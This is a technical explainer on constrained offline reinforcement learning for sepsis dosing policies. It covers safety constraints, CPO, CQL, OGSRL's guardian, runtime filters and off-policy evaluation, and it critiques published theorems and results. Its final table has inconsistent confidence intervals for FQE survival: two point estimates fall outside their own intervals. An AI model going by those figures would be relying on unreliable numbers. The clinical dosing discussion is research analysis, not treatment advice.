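The simplest remedy is a separate limit on each patient's total, such as no more than four hypotensive steps for anyone. In intensive care no policy could guarantee this, because some patients stay hypotensive whatever doctors do. A chance constraint allows a few exceptions. Writing $C$ for one patient's total number of hypotensive steps, it might require

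$$\Pr(C>4)\le 0.05$$

so that at most 5% of patients have more than four. A tail-risk constraint limits the average among the worst-affected patients instead. For the worst 10%, this average, known as the conditional value at risk, is

$$\text{CVaR}_{10\%}(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\right]}{0.1}\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold separating the worst 10% from the rest, and the formula selects the best threshold. The next table compares three invented groups of patients, each with an average of two hypotensive steps per patient.

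| Hypotensive steps per patient | Average | Patients with more than 4 | Average among the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 2 | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| 64% have 1, 32% have 2, 4% have 18 | 2 | 4% | 8.4 |
| One in nine has 18, the rest have none | 2 | 11% | 18 |

The chance constraint rejects only the last group. It accepts the middle one because it counts exceptions regardless of severity, so a patient with 18 hypotensive steps counts the same as one with five. Once a patient has passed four steps, the constraint gives the policy no further incentive to treat the hypotension. The tail average rises with every extra step, so it is the better choice where long episodes do the most damage. However, it needs more data, because in a test set of 2,000 patients it is calculated from only 200.

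Wang and colleagues use a strict chance constraint, which requires a patient to stay within the limit at every moment of the treatment with a high probability, $1-\alpha$. They guarantee this by checking at up to $K$ decisions and allowing each check to fail with a probability of at most $\alpha/(2K)$. With eight decisions, as in their main comparison, and an $\alpha$ of 5%, each check may fail only 0.3% of the time. The safety score of 100% came from 500 simulated runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. All 500 runs were of a single representative patient, so they measure the effect of random variation in that patient's course but not whether one patient in nine would be unsafe throughout.

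The "at every moment" rule suits lactate with a high limit better than it suits blood pressure. The invented patient from the beginning had a MAP of 58 on arrival, so no policy could have satisfied the rule for her with a limit of 65. A team can instead apply the rule starting a few hours after treatment begins. Wang and colleagues also measured safety only after a set time, which was 20 hours in one comparison, but starting that late leaves out the most dangerous period for a sepsis patient.

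Yan and colleagues combine both kinds of constraint. They require each patient's course to stay, with high probability, within conditions that the records cover, but they limit low oxygen saturation and low urine output only on average. They enforce the first requirement through a discounted cost of 1 for every step outside those conditions. If a course leaves them at any of 18 steps, its discounted cost is at least $\gamma^{17}$, so the probability of leaving is at most the budget divided by $\gamma^{17}$. Keeping this bound at 5% requires a budget of 0.021 with a discount factor of 0.95, or 0.042 with 0.99. The same conversion would work for oxygen saturation in principle, but policies could not meet such small budgets because many patients already have low saturation on arrival.

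### When a late hour counts less

Most teams discount safety costs in the same way as rewards, which makes later harm count less. With a discount factor of 0.95, hypotension at step 18 counts

$$0.95^{17}\approx 0.42$$

as much as hypotension at step 1. A discounted budget of 2 allows two hypotensive steps at the start, which cost 1.95, but four at the end, which cost 1.81. The policy can therefore earn room for eight more hours of hypotension by postponing it. The budget also loses its plain meaning. Policy B's three hypotensive steps would cost 2.01 if they were equally likely at any time, so B would qualify under a budget of 2 if its hypotension came slightly later than that.

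There is no medical reason to discount later safety costs, because low blood pressure is no less harmful on the third day than on the first. Discounting makes the calculation manageable when a process has no fixed end, but these treatment courses last three days. A team can discount the reward and leave the safety cost undiscounted.

In MedGym, Wang and colleagues apply the budget to the plain average cost over the 20 decisions of a 96-hour course. This solves the discounting problem but creates another when the policy also chooses when to make each decision. The gap between decisions can range from half an hour to 36 hours, and training records the cost only at decisions. If an unsafe decision has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.1 allows two of them, and each could be followed by 36 unsafe hours. The patient could then spend 72 of the 96 hours above the limit while the training cost stayed within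 budget. The reported safety figures use a regular time grid and would reveal this, but they don't affect what the policy learns. Measuring the training cost in hours above the limit would solve this problem.

A patient who dies after five steps can have at most five hypotensive steps, so early deaths can make a policy look safer, just as they can inflate a SOFA reward. The team can count every step after a death as unsafe, or put a separate limit on estimated mortality.

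### A sensitivity table

No single combination of limit and budget is clearly correct, so a team should train policies under several combinations and publish what changes between them. Suppose policies C, A and B have these results on further measures.

| Measure | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in SOFA | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Average steps with MAP below 65 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average steps with MAP below 55 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
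| Patients with more than 4 steps below 65 | 3% | 12% | 15% |
| Average steps below 65 among the worst 10% | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Steps with norepinephrine above 0.5 | 12% | 6% | 5% |

The sensitivity table then gives the best policy that each constraint allows.

| Constraint | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps below 65 | At most 1: C | At most 2: A | At most 3: B |
| Average steps below 55 | At most 0.3: C | At most 0.5: A | At most 1: B |
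| Patients with more than 4 steps below 65 | At most 5%: C | At most 10%: C | At most 15%: B |
| Average steps below 65 among the worst 10% | At most 5: C | At most 10: A | At most 12: B |
| At most 2 steps below 65 on average, plus a limit on steps with norepinephrine above 0.5 | At most 5%: none | At most 10%: A | At most 15%: A |

In a real study, the team would train a separate policy for each cell and report its doses, its Lagrange multiplier and the uncertainty of every estimate. It should choose a cell before looking at the final test patients. Otherwise it could pick whichever budget happens to look best on them.

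Here most of the middle settings lead to choosing policy A. However, the limit on patients with more than four hypotensive steps rules out A, because 12% of its patients exceed four. Before switching to C and giving up 0.9 SOFA points per patient, the team should find out who those patients are. If most of them arrived in shock that didn't respond to any dose, the constraint would give everyone else a less effective treatment without helping the patients in shock. If C keeps the same patients out of prolonged hypotension, choosing A for its better average would expose them to harm that C could prevent.

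## Training a policy within the constraints

Once a team has chosen an objective, a safety cost and a budget, it needs an algorithm that finds good doses within the budget. During training, the algorithm can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, adjust the penalty until the policy meets the budget, or allow only policy changes that keep the predicted cost within the budget. Software can also correct a trained policy's recommendations one at a time. All three training methods rely on predicted costs, and predictions from hospital records are reliable only for treatments that doctors have often given to similar patients.

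### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a constant, $\lambda$, times the safety cost from the reward at every step, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In the previous section, hypothetical policies C, A and B lowered SOFA by 1.2, 2.1 and 2.4 points and averaged one, two and three hypotensive steps. With $\lambda=0.5$ they score 0.7, 1.1 and 0.9, so training selects A, as it would for any $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.9.

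If training finds the policy with the highest combined score, no other policy gives more SOFA improvement with the same amount of hypotension or less. But the team can't set that amount in advance, so it has to guess a value of $\lambda$, train a policy, measure the resulting hypotension and try again, much as Festor and colleagues found their 30-point penalty by trial and error.

A fixed penalty also misses some useful policies. Suppose policy D lowers SOFA by 1.5 points with 1.5 hypotensive steps. If the budget is 1.5 and every patient must receive the same policy, D is the best choice, but no value of $\lambda$ gives it the highest score. At $\lambda = 0.9$, D scores 0.15 while A and C both score 0.3. A scores higher than D at every lower value of $\lambda$, and C scores higher than D at every higher value.

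### A penalty that adjusts during training

The Lagrangian method treats $\lambda$ as a price and changes it after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{estimated cost}-\text{budget})\right)$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is under it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. With a budget of 2 and a step size of 0.2, training on the hypothetical policies would go as follows.

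| Round | Price | Best policy at that price | Hypotensive steps | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | B | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | A | 2 | 0.4 |

Training settles on A without anyone having to guess the penalty weight. With a budget of 1.5, it never settles. The penalty weight rises to about 0.9 and stays near it, while the best policy alternates between A, which exceeds the budget, and C, which leaves part of it unused. Average use of the budget approaches 1.5 over many rounds, but the software may save A as the final policy. The team therefore has to check that the saved policy itself is within the budget.

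Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that adjusting the penalty weight in this way comes close to the best policy within the safety limit. Their proof assumes that an offline learner finds a nearly optimal policy at each weight, which is hard to do with hospital records. The weight also responds only to the estimated hypotension, so if the estimate misses half of it, the weight stops rising while patients are still over the limit.

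Most algorithms learn a discounted cost, but the team's budget is an undiscounted total, so discounting makes the estimate less accurate. Liu, Li and Zhang, in *C2IQL* (2025), trained a separate model to recover the undiscounted total from the discounted one. They also gave the policy its budget as an input, so one trained network can serve several budgets. That would greatly reduce the training needed to produce a table of strict, middle and loose budgets, though they tested the method on general benchmarks rather than patients.

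### Constrained policy optimization

Joshua Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017. It improves a policy in small steps and checks the predicted cost of each step before taking it. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for a new policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

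The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra future reward from giving dose $a$ now instead of following the current policy, and $A_c$ is the same quantity for cost. $J_c(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's total cost and $d$ is the budget. The last condition keeps the new policy's dose probabilities close to the current policy's, because the advantages describe the current policy and become unreliable as the new one moves away from it.

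Suppose the current policy averages 1.8 hypotensive steps and the limit is 2. CPO can accept a change predicted to add 0.1 steps, but has to scale back one predicted to add 0.4. If the policy is already over the limit, CPO first reduces the hypotensive steps without using the reward.

An update can still overshoot, by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is 5.4 hypotensive steps, on a budget of 2. Actual overshoots tend to be much smaller, but the theorem alone would not reassure a clinician. CPO also needs to run each new policy to measure its costs, so a team that has only records must first build a simulated patient.

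### A runtime filter

A filter works after training. If a rule requires some vasopressor for any patient with a MAP below 55, and the policy recommends none, the filter substitutes a permitted dose before anyone sees the recommendation. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* (2023) added hard limits of this kind to policies for sepsis and diabetes.

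Unlike any training method, a filter guarantees that every recommended dose obeys the rules, as long as the measurements are correct and at least one dose satisfies every rule. But the guarantee covers only the dose, and the patient's MAP may stay below 55 on a permitted dose. A filter that checks one decision at a time also cannot enforce a limit on total hypotension over three days.

### Keeping the policy where records exist

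Sparse records affect estimates of harm as well as estimates of benefit. Suppose 1,000 patients in some state received a common dose and 20% were hypotensive four hours later. Three others in that state received a rare dose and none was hypotensive. The estimated risk of hypotension is 20% for the common dose and zero for the rare one, although if the rare dose's true risk were also 20%, there would be a 51% chance that all three patients would avoid hypotension. An algorithm with a strict limit on hypotension will favor the rare dose. Tightening the limit can therefore push a policy towards treatments given too rarely for their harms to have been recorded.

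Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar doses. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected after giving dose $a$ in state $s$. Ordinary training moves $Q$ towards the rewards in the data. CQL adds a term to the error that training minimizes:

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{doctor}})\right]$$

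The first part pushes down the values of all doses, and the highest values most. The second pushes up the value of the dose that the doctor gave. For a single decision, the result is

$$Q(s,a)=\hat{Q}(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the uncorrected value, $\beta$ is the share of doctors who gave the dose, and $\mu$ is the weight that the learned values currently put on it.

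In an example from the first section, 400 patients received a common pair of doses worth 60 points on average, and two received a rare pair worth 100. If the learner chooses each pair half the time, $\mu/\beta$ is about 100 for the rare pair, because only 0.5% of the patients received it. CQL therefore lowers the rare pair's estimated value by about $100\alpha$ points and hardly changes the common pair's. An $\alpha$ of 0.4 brings both to about 60, and with a larger $\alpha$ the common pair scores higher. The correction would be the same if the rare pair really saved more lives, because CQL penalizes doses for being rare in the data, not for being harmful.

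CQL does not solve the problem of unfamiliar states, which Yan and colleagues stressed at NeurIPS. Doctors often give a litre of fluid in four hours, but they rarely do so six times in a row. If a policy recommends another litre at every four-hour step, the patient will have received six litres after a day. The records contain little data on such patients, so from then on the policy's estimates of both reward and cost are guesses.

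In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide how to wean patients in cardiogenic shock off small pumps that support the heart. Training subtracts reward when a simulated patient enters a condition that is rare in the data. Tumay and colleagues reported 28% more reward than earlier offline methods. Instead of subtracting reward, Yan and colleagues made familiarity with the data a constraint with its own budget.

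### OGSRL's patient model and guardian

Yan and colleagues tested their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), on 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. The policy can choose any amount of fluid and any vasopressor dose, rather than one of 25 combinations.

The patient model is a nearest-neighbor simulator. Given a patient's state and a proposed treatment, it finds the most similar steps in the records and predicts the next state from what followed them. Fixed rules then compute the reward (the reciprocal of SOFA) and the safety costs from the predicted state.

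A "guardian" classifies combinations of state and treatment as familiar or unfamiliar. In the experiments, it estimates the density of recorded combinations around each point and rejects any combination below a density threshold. A search sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded combinations falls below it. If that share is 5%, the guardian would reject one in 20 of the doctors' recorded decisions. Many of those would concern the sickest patients, since extreme conditions are rare, so the guardian is likely to allow the fewest treatment options for the patients who need them most.

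Each rejected combination adds a cost of 1. CPO then maximizes the reward while keeping this cost and the costs of low oxygen saturation and low urine output each within its limit. The guardian restricts the policy only during training and, unlike a filter, does not check recommendations at the bedside.

The experiment could not set a limit on hypotension because the 13 listed state variables do not include MAP. They are ventilation, the Glasgow Coma Scale, three measures of oxygen supply, oxygen saturation, bilirubin, two measures of urine output, total fluid received, age, gender and readmission. The omission is serious because vasopressors are given to raise blood pressure, yet two patients who match on all 13 variables get the same vasopressor recommendation even if one has a MAP of 50 and the other a MAP of 85.

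The selection method may explain why the list lacks MAP. Yan and colleagues kept measurements that correlated with SOFA above 0.2 in either direction. Doctors use vasopressors to hold MAP near a target, so a very sick patient on a high dose can have the same MAP as a mildly ill patient on none. A measurement that doctors control well will correlate poorly with severity, even if it matters a lot for the next dose. The list also lacks platelets, so the simulator cannot compute a complete SOFA score.

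### What the theorems assume

Yan and colleagues prove three results. The first concerns a theoretical version of the guardian, which encloses most of the recorded combinations in the smallest region that a polynomial can describe. They show that, with high probability, this region contains only combinations that the data support. The second result bounds the error in a policy's predicted reward or cost. The main theorem combines these two results to show that a policy trained with a sufficiently reduced budget meets the real budget and comes close to the best achievable reward with a probability of at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$, where $\beta$ is the allowed chance of leaving the familiar region and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of an estimation failure. With $\beta=5\%$ and $\delta=1\%$, this probability is at least 86%.

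The proof for the guardian has two problems. The main text of the preprint bounds the chance of failure by one formula, but the derivation in its appendix arrives at another:

$$e^{-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2}$$

$N$ is the number of recorded decisions, and $\alpha_c-\alpha$ is a tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the published formula requires 13 decisions and the derived one requires about 15,000. MIMIC-III contains enough decisions for either, so the error matters little here. A more serious problem is the step in the proof from the learned region being no larger than a region known to be safe to its lying inside that region. This does not follow, since a small circle can lie partly or wholly outside a large one.

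The bound on prediction error requires far more data than any hospital has. It contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N h^{2n+m}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $m$ the number of treatments, and $h$ the distance within which the method treats patients as similar. With 13 variables and two treatments, the exponent is 28. If $h$ is half a standard deviation and $\delta$ is 5%, bringing this term down to 0.1 takes about 80 billion recorded steps. The data set has fewer than 400,000. A larger $h$ needs less data but increases another part of the bound. The theorem also assumes that the data have a smooth density with a minimum above zero, which Yan and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. Gender, readmission and ventilation take only two values each and have no smooth density. OGSRL may still work well, but its support has to come from the experiment.

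### OGSRL's results

Yan and colleagues trained four kinds of policy with and without the guardian. CCQL is a variant of CQL from the 2023 paper on sepsis and diabetes. TRPO is a step-by-step method like CPO, but without a safety constraint. The team trained the TRPO and CPO policies in the nearest-neighbor simulator.

| Training method | Guardian | Agreement with clinicians | Treatment raised when oxygen or urine was low | Estimated mortality | Average change in fluid between steps |
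|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | No | 78.9% | 13.0% | 4.86% | 543 |
| CQL | Yes | 90.9% | 30.5% | 5.53% | 151 |
| CCQL | No | 82.7% | 3.9% | 4.81% | 460 |
| CCQL | Yes | 82.7% | 30.2% | 5.17% | 273 |
| TRPO | No | 0.004% | 2.5% | None | 167,000 |
| TRPO | Yes | 57.1% | 36.9% | 2.32% | 985 |
| CPO | No | 0.004% | 49.6% | None | 49,200 |
| CPO (full OGSRL) | Yes | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% | 647 |
| Clinicians | | | | 6.32% | 648 |

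The full method had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for standard care. The NeurIPS version's abstract gives the same headline figures as the preprint, a 78% lower mortality estimate and 51% more reward.

The most convincing result is that CPO failed without the guardian. It had explicit limits on oxygen saturation and urine output but agreed with clinicians on about four decisions in 100,000. If the fluid figures are in millilitres, as the clinicians' figure of 648 suggests, its recommendations changed by an average of 49 litres from one step to the next. No patient could survive that, but the simulator still predicted fewer unsafe oxygen and urine readings than under standard care.

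A nearest-neighbor model makes this kind of error easily. For a dose of 49 litres, it finds the closest recorded treatment, which might be five litres, and predicts the outcome those patients had. The predicted harm therefore stops increasing once the dose goes beyond the range of the data. The safety constraints cannot prevent this error because they also depend on the simulator's predictions. Such recommendations are strong evidence that a constrained learner needs something to keep it close to the recorded data. They are weaker evidence for this particular guardian, since a simple cap on each dose would also have ruled them out, and the comparison did not include one.

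The mortality estimate deserves much less confidence, because the same kind of simulator was used to train and evaluate the policy. TRPO and CPO search for treatments that the simulator rewards, including any it rewards by mistake, and evaluating them in a similar simulator repeats those mistakes and makes mortality look lower. The evaluation model also used all the records, so it could draw on the test patients' own outcomes. CQL learned directly from the records and could not exploit the simulator's errors, which biases the comparison against it. Adding the guardian to CQL and CCQL raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53% and from 4.81% to 5.17%, respectively.

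The physiological constraints contributed less than the guardian. Compared with standard care, the full method cut the share of states with low urine output by 19.6%, and guarded TRPO, which had no limit on urine output, cut it by 19.0%. Low oxygen saturation fell by 49.8% under the full method but by 59.4% under guarded CQL, which had no oxygen limit. The reward may partly explain this, because SOFA already penalizes poor oxygenation and low urine output. A constraint on something the reward omits would be a better test of constrained training.

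### Constrained training followed by a filter

A policy that stays close to the records can still break treatment guidelines, because doctors often break them too. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) combined a Lagrangian penalty with a runtime filter. They used ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment built from MIMIC-III, and wrote four rules based on the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline.

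After constrained training, 22.88% of the policy's decisions still broke a rule, the lowest rate among the methods compared. The filter then changed about 21% of decisions and brought the rate down to 0.41%. Over a stay of 14 four-hour steps, this is a fall from about three violations per patient to one for every 17 patients. A filter that always had a permitted dose available would leave no violations, so some states may have had no dose that satisfied all four rules.

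The effect of filtering on survival is unclear. Zhang and Mi report a survival rate of 78.4% for the constrained policy before filtering, and their abstract gives no rate for the filtered policy. The two rates could differ considerably. If the filter changes 21% of decisions and the changes are spread evenly, 96% of patients with 14-step stays have at least one dose replaced, and the average among these patients is about three. The policy chose each dose assuming that its later recommendations would be followed, so replacing a dose also makes that assumption false for the earlier doses that the filter left unchanged.

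The rules could raise survival by correcting mistakes that the policy learned from sparse data, or lower it by blocking treatments that work. Running the filtered policy in the ICU-Sepsis simulation could show which happens there, and takes no more effort than running the original policy.

A better design would also apply the filter during training, so that the algorithm could learn what happens after the filter replaces an action and plan for it. If training finds the best policy under the filter, that policy must do at least as well in the simulation as one filtered only afterwards, because training could also have chosen that one. The filter should stay in place after training, in case a patient is unlike any in the training data. Keeping the rules in a separate program also makes them easier to update. A team could adapt the filter to the 2026 guideline's earlier use of vasopressors in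 an afternoon, though the policy would still reflect the old rules until someone retrained it.

### Safety between measurements

All of these methods check safety only when the policy makes a decision. In their continuous-time paper, Wang and colleagues let the policy choose both the treatment and the time until the next decision, up to a maximum number of decisions. The allowance for changes between decisions, described in the previous section, therefore grows with the waiting time. For a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol per litre, the requirement has the form

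$$\text{lactate}+\frac{e^{\kappa\tau}-1}{\kappa}\,b+\text{allowance for random variation}\le 8.5$$

where $\tau$ is the time until the next decision, $b$ is the rate at which the patient could start to drift, and $\kappa$ is how quickly the drift accelerates.

Suppose lactate is 6.0, $b$ is 0.2 mmol per litre per hour and $\kappa$ is 0.1 per hour. Ignoring random variation, the allowance is 2.45 for an eight-hour wait and 4.64 for a 12-hour wait, so the patient can safely wait eight hours for the next decision but not 12. Wang and colleagues prove that if every decision passes this test, the patient stays within the limit throughout with the required probability. This guarantee depends on valid upper bounds on the drift and on random variation, which a team would have to estimate from data.

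Wang and colleagues simplified the test for their experiments. Adjusting the allowance to the patient and the waiting time made training unstable, so they used a constant margin instead. The policy then had no built-in incentive to return sooner to a patient who was deteriorating quickly. They compared four algorithms, CPO, PCPO, SAC and TRPO, in a simulation of one representative patient, with eight decisions either evenly spaced or at times the policy chose. PCPO is related to CPO and takes a step to improve the reward, then moves the policy back within the constraint. SAC and TRPO have no safety constraint.

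| Algorithm | Safety constraint | Safe runs, even spacing | Safe runs, chosen times | Mean SOFA, even spacing | Mean SOFA, chosen times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Yes | 0.6% | 100% | 8.15 | 7.85 |
| PCPO | Yes | 4.6% | 99.6% | 8.06 | 7.92 |
| SAC | No | 0% | 25.8% | 8.25 | 8.92 |
| TRPO | No | 0.2% | 3.2% | 8.08 | 8.59 |

Neither a safety constraint nor flexible timing was enough on its own. With evenly spaced treatments, policies trained with CPO and PCPO almost always exceeded the lactate limit of 8.5. Either no evenly spaced treatment could keep this patient's lactate below the limit, or training failed to find one. A constrained algorithm returns a policy even when no policy can meet the limit, so the team has to check that the result satisfies the constraint.

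The two safest policies had almost the same safety scores but behaved very differently. CPO with chosen times intensified treatment in 88% of the situations that called for it, while PCPO did so in only 16%. A lactate limit of 8.5 is lenient enough to allow both behaviors.

The advantage of flexible timing did not carry over to MedGym, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of many simulated patients. There they used TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier and did not account for the time between decisions. The safety constraint covered high lactate, low oxygen saturation and high vasopressor doses. The table shows how long 70 held-out patients spent with lactate below 4.0.

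| Policy trained on | Safe time, fixed times | Safe time, chosen times | Mean SOFA, fixed times | Mean SOFA, chosen times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average patient | 89.2% | 89.4% | 7.96 | 7.45 |
| A group of similar patients | 91.5% | 88.4% | 7.23 | 7.16 |
| The individual patient | 97.5% | 96.0% | 6.41 | 6.20 |

Choosing the times lowered SOFA slightly in every row but did not make patients safer. This fits with MedGym training counting costs only at decisions. The missing allowance is therefore a likely reason the results differ from those in the continuous-time paper, though the experiments also used different algorithms, limits and patients.

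No hospital could have the individual policies when treatment starts, although they look best, because each one learned from a simulator fitted to the patient's whole record, including the days the policy was supposed to manage. A new patient's results would be closer to those in the top row. In that row, with fixed times, lactate alone was above its limit 10.8% of the time, which roughly uses up the budget of 0.1 per decision and leaves nothing for low oxygen or high vasopressor doses.

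Wang and colleagues also trained policies from fixed data sets, as a team with only hospital records would have to, and tested them on ten simulated patients. A standard algorithm with no protection against unfamiliar treatments, trained on data from many patients, kept lactate below 4.0 for 79% of the time, compared with 90% for CQL with a guardian. But the data came from the patients' own individual policies, which had kept lactate below 4.0 for 100% of the time, so staying close to the data was almost guaranteed to be safe. Staying close to hospital records does not give the same assurance, because clinicians in MIMIC-III often took no action after very low blood pressure, and a guardian would accept that inaction as familiar.

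## Estimating benefit and harm from old records

Training produces an estimate of how well a policy will do, but that estimate is usually too high. The algorithm picks each dose because its predicted value is high, and some of those predictions are high by mistake. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that training estimates for stroke drugs were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation, over about 450 training runs. Testing a policy in a simulator like the one used to train it, as Yan and colleagues did with OGSRL, risks the same bias.

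Researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a policy would have performed if doctors had followed it. The two main methods are importance weighting, which counts some recorded patients more than others, and fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts outcomes one step at a time. Both can estimate a safety cost as well as the reward.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Doctors gave norepinephrine to 30 of them, and 3 of those were hypotensive four hours later. Of the 70 who didn't get the drug, 21 were hypotensive. A new policy would give the drug to 60% of such patients, so each treated patient counts as 2 (60/30) and each untreated patient as 0.57 (40/70). The weighted number of hypotensive patients is 3 × 2 + 21 × 0.57, or 18, compared with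 24 under the doctors' treatment.

Over a whole stay, the method multiplies these ratios together:

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\qquad \hat V_r=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}\qquad \hat V_{c_j}=\frac{\sum_i w_i C_{i,j}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would choose the recorded dose, which the team has to estimate. $R_i$ is patient $i$'s total reward, and $C_{i,j}$ is that patient's total for safety cost $j$. The same weights apply to the reward and every cost. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias but keeps each estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes.

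Weights vary enormously between patients with long stays. A patient whose ratio is 1.2 at each of 18 steps has a weight of 26.6, while one whose ratio is 0.8 at each step has a weight of 0.018. The first patient counts about 1,500 times as much as the second, although the policy and the doctors differed only slightly at each step.

A policy that recommends only one dose in each state makes this worse, because a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match the policy through 13 steps. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied 19,275 sepsis patients whose stays averaged 13 steps, and kept a fifth for testing. At 50% agreement, they could expect less than one complete match in the test set.

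One study compared a learned policy with the doctors' own treatment, random doses and no treatment at all. Survival scored +100 and death −100, but estimates that were not divided by the total weight were many orders of magnitude outside that range. With the division, the typical estimates for the four policies were close together and varied widely between test sets. A version that added a fitted model ranked the learned policy first, but the policy had no lead without the model. The model's own estimate was about 70, although a score of 50 already meant that nobody died. *Position* (2024) likewise found, in more than 17,000 evaluation runs on sepsis data, that random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method.

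Harm is easier to estimate than survival in one respect, because it can be measured over a shorter period. Hypotension on the first day depends only on the doses up to that point, so the weights need to cover only six four-hour steps. The weights of the two patients above then differ 11-fold instead of 1,500-fold. A team can report the estimated harm for each day separately, though estimates for later days will be less certain.

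Statistical methods cannot make up for missing information about why doctors treated patients as they did. Suppose doctors withheld norepinephrine from the 70 patients partly because those patients looked well at the bedside. The 30% rate of hypotension without the drug would then understate the risk for sicker patients. Weighting cannot correct this bias if the record does not include how the patients looked.

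### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the long product of ratios. For a safety cost, it learns a function $Q_c(s,a)$, the total future cost of giving dose $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The algorithm repeatedly moves each value towards

$$c+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_c(s',a')$$

where $c$ is the recorded cost of the step and $s'$ is the state that followed. Replacing $c$ with the reward gives the estimate of benefit. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) proposed this method as part of an algorithm for learning policies under several constraints at once.

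Suppose each step that ends in low blood pressure costs 1, and the policy gives norepinephrine whenever pressure is low. In the records, 40% of patients with low pressure who received the drug still had low pressure at the end of the step. Among patients with normal pressure who received the treatment the policy recommends, 10% had low pressure by the end. With one step left, the expected cost is therefore 0.4 from low pressure and 0.1 from normal pressure. With two steps left, the expected cost from low pressure is

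$$0.4+0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.1=0.62$$

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can use records from different patients for each step, so no patient has to have followed the policy for a whole stay. This makes its estimates much less variable than those from importance weighting. But when doctors never gave the recommended dose to similar patients, the network estimates its value from other doses, and the output doesn't show this. A team using FQE should report how many of the policy's recommendations have few precedents in the records.

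Basic FQE also estimates only an average. To estimate the share of patients with more than four hypotensive steps, a team can add a running count of those steps to the state and assign a penalty of 1 when the count first reaches five. Without discounting, the expected total penalty equals the probability that a patient has more than four such steps.

### How many patients the estimate depends on

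The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much information remains after weighting:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of patients when all weights are equal. If one patient has a weight of 26.6 and 999 others each have a weight of 0.018, the ESS is 2.8, because that one patient accounts for 60% of the total weight.

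A small ESS is especially misleading for rare harms. Suppose that none of 100 equally weighted patients develops a dangerous heart rhythm. If the true rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases, since $0.97^{100}\approx0.05$. Finding no cases therefore rules out only rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.5% takes an ESS of about 600. These figures are approximate when the weights are unequal.

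Sun and Tang reported ESS for policies with different step lengths, keeping about 2,760 stays for testing. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0, so the estimates can be read as survival percentages. The figure for clinicians was 94.1. The table shows policies trained with their more stable method, each evaluated at its own step length. The last column shows the result of the calculation above for each ESS.

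| Step length | ESS | Survival by weighting (95% interval) | Survival by FQE (95% interval) | Event rate still possible after no events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 94.4 (94.7 to 94.9) | 6.1% |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) | 95.4 (95.0 to 95.3) | 3.6% |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) | 95.3 (95.4 to 95.7) | 1.8% |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) | 96.7 (96.5 to 96.9) | 1.0% |

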